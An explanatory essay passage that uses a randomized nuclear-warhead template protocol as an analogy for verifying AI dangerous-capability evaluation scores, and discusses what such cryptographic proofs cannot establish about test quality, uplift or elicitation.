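The owner could cheat by preparing a set of detectors that makes a fake look genuine. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the template and which on the tested object. If one set suits only the fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of using it on the template and seeing a mismatch. The chance of cheating going undetected through *n* independent rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand after ten.

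The 2014 work relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the comparison in a laboratory, using metal cubes instead of warheads.

### What these methods can't prove

The warhead protocol shows that a test can reveal one fact about a secret object and nothing else. Computer scientists have built similar proofs for AI models. A developer could prove that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular score, without releasing the model's weights. Outsiders could then be confident that neither the agency nor the developer had invented the score. If the developer also proved that its public service ran the model with that fingerprint, outsiders would know that the developer hadn't tested one model and released another.

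But a proof that a model scored 12% is valid even if the questions are useless. It can't show that the test covers the stage where would-be weapon makers get stuck, or that the threshold is in the right place. It also can't establish how much uplift the score implies, or rule out that better elicitation would raise the score.

A cleared panel can judge those things, but it can't prove that the agency showed it everything. Comparing scores means treating the classified test as correct, so any faults in that test carry over to the comparison.

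Warhead inspectors also need a template they can trust. They might get one by taking the warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on. AI evaluators have no equivalent, because nobody has publicly identified a model that gave someone decisive help with a nuclear weapon.
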